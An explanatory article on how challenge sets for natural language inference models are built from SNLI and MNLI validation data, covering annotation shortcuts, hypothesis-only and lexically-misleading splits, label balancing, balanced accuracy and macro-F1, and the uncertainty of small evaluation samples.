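# Challenge sets for natural language inference models: how they are built from validation data and what accuracy drops mean

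## The inference task, its benchmarks and the idea of a challenge set

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding what one short text implies about another. Researchers call the first text the premise and the second the hypothesis. A model reads both and answers with one of three labels, which *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022), a test suite for negation, defines by truth values. Suppose the premise is true. Then the label is

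- **entailment** if the hypothesis must be true,
- **contradiction** if the hypothesis must be false,
- **neutral** if the hypothesis may be true or false and the context does not settle which.

For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field," the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral because it could be true, but the premise does not establish that the dogs are puppies or that there is a stick. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction because the dogs cannot run and sit at once.

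The contradiction label assumes that both sentences describe the same scene. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) give the example of one sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic, which contradict each other only if the reader takes them to be about the same boat. Without this convention, few sentences other than broad universal claims would contradict each other. If the convention were applied without limit, a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court would contradict a sentence about someone's lunch. The labels therefore record what an ordinary reader would conclude using common knowledge, which is a looser standard than formal logic.

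Researchers took up the task because it seemed to isolate language understanding. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, argue that the only hard problem a model must solve in this task is working out what sentences mean, which includes handling quantifiers, tense, belief and ambiguity. If they are right, high accuracy is evidence of understanding. Other researchers built challenge sets because they doubted this.

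### How SNLI and MNLI came about

Two collections of labelled pairs dominate the field. Before the first, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), the hand-labelled sets from the annual textual entailment competitions held fewer than a thousand pairs each, too few to train a neural network. Bowman and colleagues collected 570,152 pairs for SNLI by paying about 2,500 crowdworkers to write the hypotheses. Each worker saw the caption of a photograph but not the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The example of the two dogs comes from the workers' instructions. Using photographs also solved most of the problem raised by the boat example, because a worker could assume that the old and new captions described the same dog.

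Captions describe visible scenes, however, and words like "yesterday", "know" or "should" rarely appear in them. Williams and colleagues therefore built the Multi-Genre corpus (MNLI), with 433,000 pairs, from ten kinds of written and spoken English, including fiction, telephone calls, travel guides and the 9/11 Commission report. Their procedure was nearly the same. A worker read a line of text and wrote one sentence that was definitely correct about the situation, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect.

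Other workers can overrule the label the writer intended. Each pair in about a tenth of SNLI, and each MNLI pair outside the training data, got labels from four more workers. Together with the writer's own label, these make five votes, and a label with at least three votes becomes the gold label, the one that counts as correct. One SNLI item pairs "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" with "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella". Three votes went to neutral, one to entailment and one to contradiction, so the gold label is neutral. About 2 percent of the relabelled pairs have no label with three votes. These have a dash in place of a gold label, and researchers normally leave them out. Most SNLI training pairs, and all MNLI training pairs, have only the writer's label.

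Since each premise yielded one hypothesis per label, the three labels come out almost equally common. Potts (2020), in a notebook for a Stanford course, counted them in the training data:

| Training data | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | No gold label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 183,416 | 182,764 | 183,187 | 785 |
| MNLI | 130,899 | 130,900 | 130,903 | 0 |

The MNLI counts differ by at most four. The wider spread in SNLI probably comes from the relabelling, which changed the labels of some training pairs. Because the labels are nearly balanced across each collection, a model that gives the same answer to every pair scores only about a third, but a subset may be less balanced.

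### How the writing task creates shortcuts

Workers who must write a false sentence for caption after caption fall into habits, and the easiest is to deny whatever the caption describes. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, gives the example of the premise "A boy in a large pool" and the hypothesis "Nobody is in a pool". In SNLI's training data, the phrase "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times, always with the label contradiction.

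A model can learn from this to answer contradiction whenever the hypothesis contains "nobody is". That answer will nearly always be right on more data from the same source, even if the model ignores the premise. But if the same hypothesis follows a premise about an empty pool, the correct label is entailment, and the model still answers contradiction. A shortcut is a surface feature of this kind, which predicts the label in a dataset without the model having to draw the inference. Researchers estimate how accurate a model can be using such features with a hypothesis-only classifier, which never sees the premise.

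In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) suspect that the instructions to workers caused some of what they call "annotation artifacts". In the instructions' example about dogs, the true sentence replaces "dogs" with the more general "animals", and the neutral one adds a purpose, "to catch a stick". Workers repeatedly used both techniques in the sentences they wrote.

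Individual items can still be correct despite these patterns. "Nobody is in a pool" does contradict the caption about the boy. Gururangan and colleagues point out that the problem is in the sample, which has too many contradictions of one kind and too few negated sentences that are true. Most shortcuts also predict the label much less reliably than "nobody is". Williams and colleagues found that 48 percent of the MNLI validation items containing a negation are contradictions, compared with roughly a third of items overall. A model that relied on negation alone would often be wrong on these items, but it would still do better than guessing.

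### Why validation data is the usual raw material

Machine learning researchers divide a benchmark into training, validation and test data. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) describes this practice as the one simple trick the field depends on. Developers fit the model to the training data. They use the validation data, also called the development set, to compare versions of the model, choose settings and decide when to stop training. They keep the test data for a final score. SNLI has 10,000 validation pairs and 10,000 test pairs, and MNLI has 20,000 of each. Half of MNLI's validation pairs are "matched", meaning that they come from the five genres in the training data, and half are "mismatched", meaning that they come from five other genres.

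Most challenge sets that researchers derive from these corpora start from validation pairs, partly because their labels are available. Researchers need the labels to sort items by label or to work out how an edit affects one. MNLI's test labels are not public. On the corpus's web page, *MultiNLI*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman send researchers to an online competition that scores their predictions, and evaluating models on a selected subset of the test data required a separate competition. SNLI's test labels are public, but good practice is to leave the test data alone until development is over. Potts omitted the code for loading it from the course software to discourage students from using it early. Training pairs also have public labels, but the model has already learned from them, and most were labelled by only one person.

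Validation pairs also come with a baseline, because developers routinely report validation accuracy. Readers can see how a model scores on ordinary items before looking at the difficult ones. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) print validation accuracy beside the result of every test.

Goel, Rajani and colleagues (2021) explain in *Robustness Gym* that validation accuracy estimates later performance well when the later data come from the same distribution as the training data, and overestimates it when they do not. Matched validation pairs are useful for building a challenge set because they resemble the training pairs in genre, style and manner of collection. If a researcher changes one thing about them and accuracy falls, a new topic or an unfamiliar kind of writing is unlikely to be the cause.

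The practice has continued through several generations of models. *Lost in Inference* (2024) evaluates large language models on the validation sets of both corpora, without the MNLI items that lack a gold label. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, remove and shuffle words in MNLI's matched validation set to test eight such models. One drawback of public labels is memorisation. Language models learn from enormous amounts of web text, which may include a benchmark that has been online for years, so a model could recognise an item instead of solving it. A smaller drawback is that developers have often tuned a model on the same validation pairs, which slightly inflates its baseline accuracy.

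### Selecting and editing

A challenge set is an evaluation set that a researcher selects or edits to test one suspected weakness or ability. The idea is older than NLI benchmarks. According to the survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), researchers built "test suites" for machine translation around 1990, and in 1996 Cooper and colleagues built one for inference, with items on quantifiers, plurals and other aspects of meaning. The survey contrasts these with benchmarks drawn from natural text, where each construction appears about as often as people use it. A model can fail on every example of a rare construction with almost no loss in overall accuracy. In a test suite, researchers control what each item tests, but the constructions no longer appear at their natural frequencies.

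Goel and colleagues sort the current methods into four groups. One uses entirely new examples or other existing datasets. Another uses attacks, in which someone searches for inputs that make a model fail. In the other two, a researcher either selects or edits existing benchmark items.

*Selecting* keeps only the items with a certain property. The sentences stay as people wrote them, so the gold labels still hold. To find out whether a model depends on negation to recognise contradictions, a researcher could keep only the contradictions whose hypotheses contain no negation word. This would keep "The pets are sitting on a couch" and remove "Nobody is in a pool". However, the selected set can differ from the full one in ways the researcher didn't intend. For example, its sentences may be longer or its labels less balanced.

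*Editing* starts from a seed item and changes its text. Naik and colleagues added the words "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis in MNLI's validation data. One premise reads "Possibly no other country has had such a turbulent history", and its hypothesis becomes "The country's history has been turbulent and false is not true". The addition is true in every situation, and joining a statement *h* to something that is always true leaves its truth value as it was:

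*h* ∧ true = *h*

A label-preserving edit leaves the correct label unchanged, whether that label is entailment, contradiction or neutral. Such an edit can add "not" to the hypothesis, and a model that associates "not" with contradiction may then change its answer. A label-changing edit is a small alteration that makes a different label correct, such as moving the boys in a premise from outside to inside, and the model should change its answer. Some researchers instead remove information, for instance by deleting all the nouns, and then it can be unclear whether any label is still correct.

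For either method the usual measure is the accuracy drop, which Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, call the performance gap:

accuracy drop = accuracy on the original items − accuracy on the challenge items

Accuracy drops are measured in percentage points. If a model labels 850 of 1,000 seed items correctly and 640 of the edited versions, its accuracy falls from 85 to 64 percent, a drop of 21 points. This is a net figure, so it would be the same whether the model went wrong on 210 items it used to get right and corrected none, or went wrong on 250 and corrected 40.

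The choice of items for the baseline accuracy also matters. With an edited set, the natural choice is the seed items. *Automatic Construction of Evaluation Suites for Natural Language Generation Datasets* (2021) notes that when only part of the validation data is edited, comparing accuracy on the edited items with accuracy on the full validation set is sound only when that part is a large enough random sample. A selected set has no seed items, so its baseline has to come from other items, usually the full validation set.

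### What a drop might mean

Naik and colleagues ask whether good benchmark scores come from sophisticated pattern matching or from real competence. A large drop in accuracy does not by itself settle the question. For example, if a model's accuracy falls when "and false is not true" is added to the end of each hypothesis, the model may be unable to work out what a sentence with "not" in it means. Or it may be able to learn this easily but not have had the chance, because its training data contained so few true negated sentences. Liu and colleagues call the first a model weakness and the second a dataset weakness. Potts (2020), in *Adversarial testing*, likewise asks whether any failed test is "a failing of the model or of the dataset".

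Flaws in the challenge set may also cause a drop in accuracy. An edit meant to preserve the label can produce a sentence so odd that people also find it hard to judge, and an automatic edit sometimes produces an item whose gold label is plainly wrong. Strange wording may also bias the model towards one label regardless of the item. The absence of a drop needs equally careful interpretation, because the model may be relying on a shortcut that the edit left in place.

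All of these explanations would produce a similar drop in accuracy, so the size of the drop cannot show which is right, but other results can help distinguish them. If the training data were at fault, training the model on a small number of edited items should close most of the gap. If the model itself were incapable of handling such items, the gap should remain after that training. If the labels were at fault, people who label the edited items afresh should disagree with the existing labels. If the model is defaulting to one label, its accuracy should fall on the other two and hold steady or rise on that one.

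## Selecting hard examples from validation data

Researchers who select items instead of editing them need only a rule for which ones to keep. The rule can be a list of words, but more often it uses a second model that lacks something inference requires, such as access to the premise. Researchers run this model on the evaluation items and keep the ones it gets wrong, because an item it gets right may not require inference.

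### The hypothesis-only split

Gururangan and colleagues built the best-known set of this kind. They removed the premises from the SNLI and MNLI training data and trained fastText, a simple text classifier, to predict each label from the hypothesis alone. FastText treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and two-word phrases. In each test set, they called the items it labelled correctly "easy" and the rest "hard". Then they trained ordinary NLI models on the complete training data, including premises, and scored them on both parts. They split test data, but the same procedure works on validation data.

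FastText labelled 67.0 percent of the SNLI items correctly, 53.9 percent of the matched MNLI items and 52.3 percent of the mismatched ones. Always giving the most common label would have scored 34 or 35 percent. The hard part is therefore a third of SNLI and nearly half of MNLI. Three of the best models of the time scored as follows, in percent:

| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MNLI matched, all | MNLI matched, easy | MNLI matched, hard |
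|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention Model | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| Enhanced Sequential Inference Model (ESIM) | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| Densely Interactive Inference Network (DIIN) | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

DIIN's accuracy is 13.8 points lower on the hard part of SNLI than on the full set. The gap between the easy and hard parts is larger, at 20.7 points, because the full set includes the hard examples, which lower its accuracy. Comparing results across papers requires knowing which of these two differences each paper reports.

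Gururangan and colleagues conclude that most of the models' success comes from the easy items. This is partly because easy items make up 67 percent of the SNLI test set, so a model equally accurate on easy and hard items would also get 67 percent of its correct answers from the easy ones. DIIN gets about 72 percent of its correct answers from them. The difference is clearer in its mistakes, about two-thirds of which are on the hard third of the items.

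The two parts are also less distinct than their names suggest. Imagine that fastText either finds a reliable clue in the hypothesis or guesses among the three labels. It would then reach 67 percent on SNLI by finding a clue in half the items and guessing a third of the others correctly:

0.50 + 0.50 × ⅓ ≈ 0.67

Assuming that a hypothesis-only classifier guesses at random among the three labels when it finds no clue, it finds a clue in only 31 percent of the MNLI items, and more than two-fifths of the items it labels correctly (the easy part) are lucky guesses. The hard part is also a mixture of hypotheses with a clue that points to the wrong label and hypotheses with no clue.

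Listing the clues in advance avoids this mixture. In *HypoNLI* (2020), an item is hard only if every listed word pattern in its hypothesis is linked to a wrong label, and easy only if every one is linked to the gold label. Items with both kinds of pattern are in neither group. The sets are small, with 1,760 hard and 327 easy items from the SNLI test data and 1,032 hard and 410 easy ones from MNLI's matched validation data. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) applies a similar rule to features with a statistically significant link to a label in the training data, and gets 333 hard and 76 easy NLI items. A model that ignored the listed patterns should score about equally on the two groups, so a gap is easier to interpret than one from the fastText split. But the researcher has to know the patterns beforehand, and most items contain none of them.

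### How much the hypothesis gives away

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) independently developed the same baseline in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. Their neural network turns the hypothesis into a vector and predicts the label from that vector. It scored 69.0 percent on SNLI's test data, and 55.5 and 55.2 percent on MNLI's matched and mismatched validation data, slightly more than fastText.

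They tried ten datasets in all and beat the most common label on six. The relative gains were largest on SNLI and MNLI, the two datasets whose hypotheses people had written to order. To find the clues, they computed how often each word *w* occurs with each label *l*:

p(*l* | *w*) = count(*w*, *l*) / count(*w*)

In SNLI, 88 percent of the 108 hypotheses with the word "sleeping" were contradictions, and 93 percent of the 44 with "tall" were neutral. Photo captions usually describe people doing something, so a worker can contradict almost any of them by writing that the person is asleep.

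Some clues in a hypothesis reflect legitimate knowledge. One of the ten datasets asks about the participants in an event, with hypotheses such as "The campaign was sentient". A model that knows campaigns are not sentient can tell that this is false regardless of the premise. In another dataset, the clue was bad grammar. Of 50 hypotheses that the classifier correctly labelled as entailed, 88 percent were grammatical, compared with 20 percent of 50 that it correctly labelled as not entailed. A hypothesis-only score combines both kinds of clue, and they can be separated only by inspecting the items.

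The problem extends beyond captions and human writers. *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021) reports that a hypothesis-only fastText classifier scored 62.6 on clinical sentences, compared with 33.3 for always guessing the most common label. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) finds such clues in hypotheses written by language models. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses did much better on other language models' hypotheses than on SNLI, which suggests that the models share writing patterns that differ from those of the crowdworkers.

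Stronger classifiers do not always find more clues. Román Jaimes trained ELECTRA-Small, a small pretrained language model, on SNLI hypotheses alone and got 61.6 percent accuracy, less than fastText had reached seven years earlier. A split based on ELECTRA-Small would put 38 percent of the items in the hard part, compared with 33 percent for fastText. Which items count as hard thus depends on the classifier used to select them, so results from different splits are not directly comparable.

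### Selecting against a model that ignores word order

A hypothesis-only classifier cannot detect shortcuts that involve both sentences, such as matching words. Nie, Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models*, therefore gave the model they used to select examples both sentences, but without their word order. Word order can determine the label, but a model that ignores it cannot distinguish "The dog is chasing the cat" from "The cat is chasing the dog", because they contain the same words.

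Their selecting model is a softmax regression, which gives each feature a weight for each label and converts the totals into probabilities. The features record which nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs occur in the premise, which occur in the hypothesis, and which pairs occur with one word in each. For an item *x* with gold label *c**, the "lexically-misleading score" is the highest probability that the regression gives to any wrong label:

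LMS(*x*, *c**) = max p(*c* | *x*) over all *c* ≠ *c**

Nie and colleagues keep the items whose score is at least a threshold λ. They select confident mistakes because the regression's confidence tends to be low when a word was rare in its training data, and a model with a larger vocabulary might solve such an item without using word order. A higher threshold gives a purer but smaller set. From SNLI's validation data, λ = 0.7 keeps 999 items and λ = 0.95 keeps 148. Solving one of the 999 depends on recognising that "not standing" and "sitting" describe the same state, although "not" and the pair "sitting"/"standing" both suggest a contradiction.

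The next table gives accuracy in percent on all validation items and on those selected with λ = 0.7. For "ESIM without order", Nie and colleagues replaced the ESIM layers that read a sentence in sequence with layers that do not. "One annotator" is the share of items on which one of the five human labels matches the gold label.

| | SNLI, all | SNLI, selected | MNLI matched, all | MNLI matched, selected |
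|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 88.2 | 55.3 | 76.2 | 48.3 |
| ESIM with a syntax tree | 88.1 | 57.5 | 76.1 | 48.9 |
| DIIN | 88.1 | 57.2 | 78.7 | 54.1 |
| ESIM without order | 82.4 | 40.5 | 69.0 | 30.3 |
| One annotator | 88.3 | 80.8 | 88.5 | 86.5 |
| Most common label | 33.8 | 43.3 | 35.5 | 35.2 |

Removing word order lowers ESIM's accuracy by only 5.8 points on the full SNLI validation set, but the two versions differ by 14.8 points on the selected items. Selection can therefore reveal a difference between models that is hard to see in ordinary validation accuracy, and this may be its best use.

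The version with a syntax tree leads on all three validation sets, which Nie and colleagues take as evidence that grammatical structure helps. On SNLI, though, its lead is about 22 of the 999 items, which could be chance. They recommend using the selected items to analyse models rather than as a competitive benchmark, because the items are few and noisy.

### Selecting by training dynamics

The selecting models so far contribute only their final predictions. Another approach also looks at how a model's predictions developed during training. *Dataset Cartography* (2020) uses the probability that a model gives to an item's gold label after each epoch, or pass through the training data. If pₑ is that probability after epoch *e*, and there are *E* epochs, then

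confidence = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_E) / *E*

variability = the standard deviation of p₁, …, p_E

An item with probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.97 over three epochs has high confidence and low variability, so it counts as easy to learn. An item with 0.10, 0.05 and 0.08 has low confidence and low variability, so it counts as hard to learn. An item with 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4 has high variability, so it counts as ambiguous. The method does not require a full training run. On WinoGrande, a benchmark of commonsense reasoning, variability computed from a run that stopped early correlated highly with variability from a complete run.

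*How Hard is this Test Set?* (Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues, 2024) uses training dynamics to sort the test items of NLI benchmarks into three levels of difficulty. On the hardest level, models score much lower, and measures of spurious correlation between surface features and labels are also lower. The drop in correlation is more informative than the drop in accuracy. If an item is in the hardest group because one model had low confidence on it, similar models will probably do badly on it too, whatever the reason. But selecting items this way doesn't guarantee that surface features will be less predictive of their labels.

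Training dynamics do not show why an item is hard. It may require a difficult inference, contain a rare word or have the wrong gold label. Lalor, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Deep Learning Performance through an Examination of Test Set Difficulty*, instead estimated each item's difficulty from the pattern of people's responses, using methods from psychological testing. Models were less likely to label the more difficult items correctly, and as the training data grew, they learned the easy items faster than the hard ones. Part of the accuracy drop on a hard subset may therefore reflect difficulties that people also have, rather than shortcuts.

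### Why a low score is partly built in

Models that learn from the same data tend to make the same mistakes. Other models will therefore usually score lower on items that one model got wrong, even if no one has identified a weakness they share. For example, the version of ESIM without word order scores 30.3 percent on the selected MNLI items, below the 35.2 percent available from always giving the most common label. A model that merely lacked the ability to solve these items would score close to chance. To score lower, it must tend to give the same wrong answers as the regression, whose errors Nie and colleagues used to select the items.

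The size of the drop thus depends partly on the researcher's choice of λ. Raising λ from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the same ESIM model's accuracy on the selected SNLI items from 62.8 to 55.3 percent. The 999 items are only about a tenth of SNLI's validation data, so a score of 55 percent on them does not measure the share of all inferences that ESIM can draw.

Selecting hard examples also raises the share of mislabelled items. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 items have the wrong gold label and that a hypothesis-only classifier agrees with the gold label on 670 items, including 17 of the 50. The other 33 are then among the 330 hard items. A perfect reasoner would score 97 percent on the easy items and 90 percent on the hard ones, a gap of 7 points, even though it used no shortcut. Something similar may happen in SNLI, where annotators' agreement with the gold label falls by 7.6 points on the selected items.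 ESIM's accuracy falls by 32.9 points, however, so disputed labels are unlikely to explain most of its drop.

Selecting hard examples can also shift the label mix. The most common label makes up 33.8 percent of SNLI's validation data but 43.3 percent of the selected items, which helps any model that favours that label. The most common label's share hardly changes on MNLI.

A hard subset still contains shortcuts. If a researcher removes all the contradictions that contain "no", the word remains in neutral and entailment items. As Gururangan and colleagues point out, "no" then becomes a clue that the label is not contradiction. A model trained only on hard items could learn this clue. It would also miss valid inferences that it could have learned from the easy items, such as that a dog is an animal.

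Other shortcuts become visible only when a model sees both sentences. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) give an extreme example in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. They copy each SNLI item three times, give each copy a different label, and replace its premise with the name of that label. Each hypothesis then occurs equally often with all three labels, so a hypothesis-only classifier can do no better than guess. A model that also reads the premise can score 100 percent by reading the label there, without understanding the hypothesis.

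Feng and colleagues then look for a milder version of the problem in the real SNLI. A hypothesis-only classifier based on BERT, a pretrained language model, scores 70.1 percent. When it is also given the last noun of the premise, it scores 74.6 percent, a gain equal to 15 percent of the items that had been hard. In one such item, the noun is "camera" and the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying". The classifier correctly answers contradiction, apparently because children in SNLI's captions who face a camera are usually smiling. A person would not conclude from that noun alone that the boy isn't crying.

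Word overlap between the premise and hypothesis is another such shortcut. Moosavi, de Boer and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Robustness by Augmenting Training Sentences with Predicate-Argument Structures*, report that a classifier given only word-overlap features reaches 65 percent on MNLI. They evaluate their models on MNLI's hard split and on separate tests for word overlap and negation, because a training method that reduces reliance on one shortcut can increase reliance on another. Good performance on the hard split rules out little beyond dependence on the clues that the hypothesis-only classifier found.

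### Whether trained models ignore the premise

A high hypothesis-only score is a fact about a dataset. It does not establish that a model trained on both sentences ignores one of them, and simple arithmetic sets a limit on how much such a model can be doing so. Let *e* be the share of items that the hypothesis-only classifier gets right and *A* the accuracy of the full model. Even if the full model gets every easy item right, it must still earn the rest of its score on the hard ones:

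accuracy on the hard part ≥ (*A* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

In Román Jaimes's experiments, ELECTRA-Small scored 89.4 percent when given both the premise and the hypothesis, and its hypothesis-only counterpart scored 61.6 percent. The full model must therefore have correctly labelled at least 72 percent of the items that the hypothesis-only model missed, since (89.4 − 61.6) / 38.4 ≈ 0.72. A model that relied on the hypothesis in the same way as the hypothesis-only model would have got none of those items right.

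Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, object that a person who has to answer without the premise will use whatever clues remain, but may still do the task properly when given everything. To see whether models do the same, they selected SNLI items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple bag-of-words model labelled correctly, the opposite of Gururangan and colleagues' selection. They then rewrote the premises by hand so that a different label became correct, and left the hypotheses unchanged. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts the original premise about a girl walking an ox in a green field, but follows from a new premise in which the ox carries her through the Sahara.

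The set has 50 items for each of the six possible changes of label. RoBERTa, a pretrained model that Srikanth and Rudinger had trained on ordinary SNLI data, got about 73 percent of the 300 items right, while a bag-of-words model with access to both sentences got 16 percent. They write that accuracy was consistently above 70 percent, but when the label changed from neutral to entailment, RoBERTa was right on only 42 percent of the items. One possible reason is that neutral hypotheses in SNLI tend to add a detail, and the model kept treating the detail as a sign of neutrality after the new premise had confirmed it. The figure is imprecise because it is based on only 50 items, but it is too low to dismiss. Srikanth and Rudinger claim only that using the premise is necessary for inference and that the model often uses it, not that using it is sufficient.

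Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) found less reassuring results for MNLI in a larger comparison, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. They took validation items that a model had labelled entailment or contradiction and replaced each premise with one from another item chosen at random. The two sentences are then normally unrelated, so the model's answer should change to neutral. The twelve models they trained on MNLI changed their answers between 46.9 and 81.8 percent of the time. Models trained on RTE, a smaller inference dataset whose hypotheses reveal much less about the correct label, changed theirs at least 97 percent of the time.

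The two results are compatible. Srikanth and Rudinger tested one model on SNLI with premises that bear directly on the hypothesis. The random premises are irrelevant to the hypothesis, and a model trained on few unrelated pairs may not have learned to label them neutral. Consistent with this, when Elazar and colleagues added such pairs to the training data of one of the MNLI models, the rate at which it changed its answer rose from 71.5 to 99.7 percent, and its ordinary accuracy stayed the same.

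They also found that the presence of clues in a dataset does not reliably predict how models use them. On three reading comprehension datasets, models that saw only part of the input scored far above the baseline, yet models trained on the full input responded to a swapped passage or question more than 95 percent of the time. Their test can miss models that equate shared words with entailment. A random premise rarely shares many words with the hypothesis, so such a model would change its answer and be counted as attentive to the premise.

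## Sampling equal numbers per label and comparing scores fairly

Selecting hard examples can make one label more common, as it did with the SNLI items that Nie and colleagues kept. A change in the label mix can move a model's accuracy even if the items are no harder. Suppose a model labels 95 percent of entailment items correctly, 75 percent of neutral items and 85 percent of contradictions. Its overall accuracy is the average of these figures, weighted by the share of each label. With equal shares it is 85 percent. On a set with 60 percent neutral items and 20 percent of each of the others, it is

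0.20 × 95 + 0.60 × 75 + 0.20 × 85 = 81 percent

If the balanced set held the original items and the other set held the challenge items, the model's accuracy would appear to drop by 4 points, although the model is no worse at any label. A challenge set with 60 percent entailment items would instead give an accuracy of 89 percent, high enough to hide a real drop of 4 points.

Automatic edits can also change the label mix, because they often succeed on more items of one label than of another.

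### Drawing a balanced sample

A balanced sample contains the same number of items for each gold label. To build one and use it in a comparison, a researcher can

1. discard the items without a gold label and sort the rest into three groups by label;
2. draw the same number at random from each group, say 100, and record the random seed, the number that fixes the random generator's starting point (it has nothing to do with seed items);
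3. edit the drawn items and, if an edit fails on one of them, drop the original too and draw another item with the same label;
4. run every model on the same originals and the same edited versions, with the same instructions and settings.

Dropping the original along with the failed edit keeps the two sets comparable. If an edit works only on short sentences, the surviving items are short, and comparing them with all the originals would mix the effect of the edit with the effect of length. Publishing the list of drawn items is safer than publishing only the random seed, which can give a different sample if the file order or software changes. For a selected set, which has no paired originals, the researcher can draw one balanced sample from the selected items and another from the full validation set.

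Feng and Bikakis (2026), in *Learning Proposition-Level Links from Sentence-Level Supervision for Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, trained a system that translates sentences into logical formulas. They drew a balanced training sample of 30,000 pairs from each of SNLI and MNLI, 10,000 per label, and reported the random seed. They tested the system on complete evaluation sets.

Balancing makes a random sample only slightly more precise. For the model above, the standard error of its accuracy (the typical distance between a sample's result and the true value) is 2.06 points with 300 items drawn at random from balanced data, and 2.01 points with exactly 100 per label. Balancing helps more when the mix would otherwise vary a lot between samples. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows this on a set of mathematics problems. The usual 95 percent intervals contained the true score in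 58 percent of samples when each sample came from only 12 of the 35 combinations of subject and difficulty, and in 99 percent when every sample had the same mix.

### Baselines and averages

Chance accuracy is the expected score from guessing each label with equal probability. With three labels it is a third, whatever the mix of labels in the set. The majority-label baseline is the score from always giving the most common label, so it equals that label's share of the set. It is also a third on a balanced set of three labels, but it rises to 60 percent on the set with 60 percent neutral items. A model scoring 62 percent on that set does only slightly better than one that always answers "neutral".

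Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez (2026), in *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference*, tested models on a diagnostic set of 460 "entailment" items and 644 "not entailment" items. Always answering "not entailment" scores 58.3 percent on this set. Llama 3.2, a small language model, scored 60.0 percent, and Vega v2, which led the ranking on the inference benchmark RTE, scored 43.3 percent.

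Two other averages give each label equal weight without discarding any items. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the per-label accuracies:

balanced accuracy = (accuracy on entailment + accuracy on neutral + accuracy on contradiction) / 3

Macro-F1 also takes account of how often each of the model's answers is right. For a given label, precision is the share of the model's answers with that label that are correct, and recall is the share of items with that gold label that the model finds, which is the same as per-label accuracy. Then

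F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and macro-F1 is the mean of the F1 scores. F1 is high only if precision and recall both are. Always answering "not entailment" on the diagnostic set gives F1 scores of 73.7 for that label and 0 for entailment, so macro-F1 is 36.8. Llama 3.2 scores 54.3 and 64.4, with a mean of 59.4. Its accuracy was only 1.7 points above the baseline, but its macro-F1 is 22 points higher, so it was doing something more useful than repeating one answer.

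Accuracy can also overstate how well a model handles all the labels if it does best on the most common one. On SICK, an inference dataset whose test items are about 57 percent neutral, Feng and Bikakis's system scored 84.2 percent overall. Its accuracies on entailment, contradiction and neutral items were 79.1, 70.8 and 90.1 percent, which average 80.0 percent.

Balanced accuracy and macro-F1 can differ even on balanced data. One of Feng and Bikakis's comparison systems correctly labeled 95 percent of SNLI's contradictions but only 9 percent of its neutral items. Its balanced accuracy was 51.1 percent and its macro-F1 was 45.1 percent. With 9 percent recall, the F1 score for neutral could be at most about 17 percent, even with perfect precision.

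Balanced accuracy does not change when only the label mix changes, so it can be used to compare an original set with a challenge set that has a different mix. It also uses all the items. Macro-F1 does not solve the problem because it depends on precision, which changes with the number of items of other labels that could be mislabelled. Balanced accuracy is still noisy if one label is rare. With 400 neutral items and 20 contradictions, getting one more contradiction right or wrong changes balanced accuracy by 1.7 points.

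### What 25 items per label can show

An early comparison of ChatGPT with older models illustrates how little a small balanced sample can settle. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Understand Too?*, tested the January 2023 version of ChatGPT against four models of the BERT family, which they had trained on each task's full training data. Testing ChatGPT was laborious at the time, so they drew 25 validation items per label. On MNLI's matched data they got the following accuracies, in percent:

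| Model | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | All 75 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 88 | 72 | 88 | 82.7 |
| BERT-large | 76 | 80 | 92 | 82.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | 84 | 80 | 88 | 84.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 84 | 88 | 92 | 88.0 |
| ChatGPT | 92 | 80 | 96 | 89.3 |

They concluded that ChatGPT beat all four models on entailment "by a clear margin". But each item counts for 4 percentage points, so ChatGPT's 92 percent is 23 correct answers and BERT-base's 88 percent is 22.

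A confidence interval shows how uncertain such a figure is. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items of a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible items. A 95 percent interval comes from a method that would capture the model's accuracy on that population in 95 percent of such draws. For an observed accuracy *p* on *n* items, the simplest method is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

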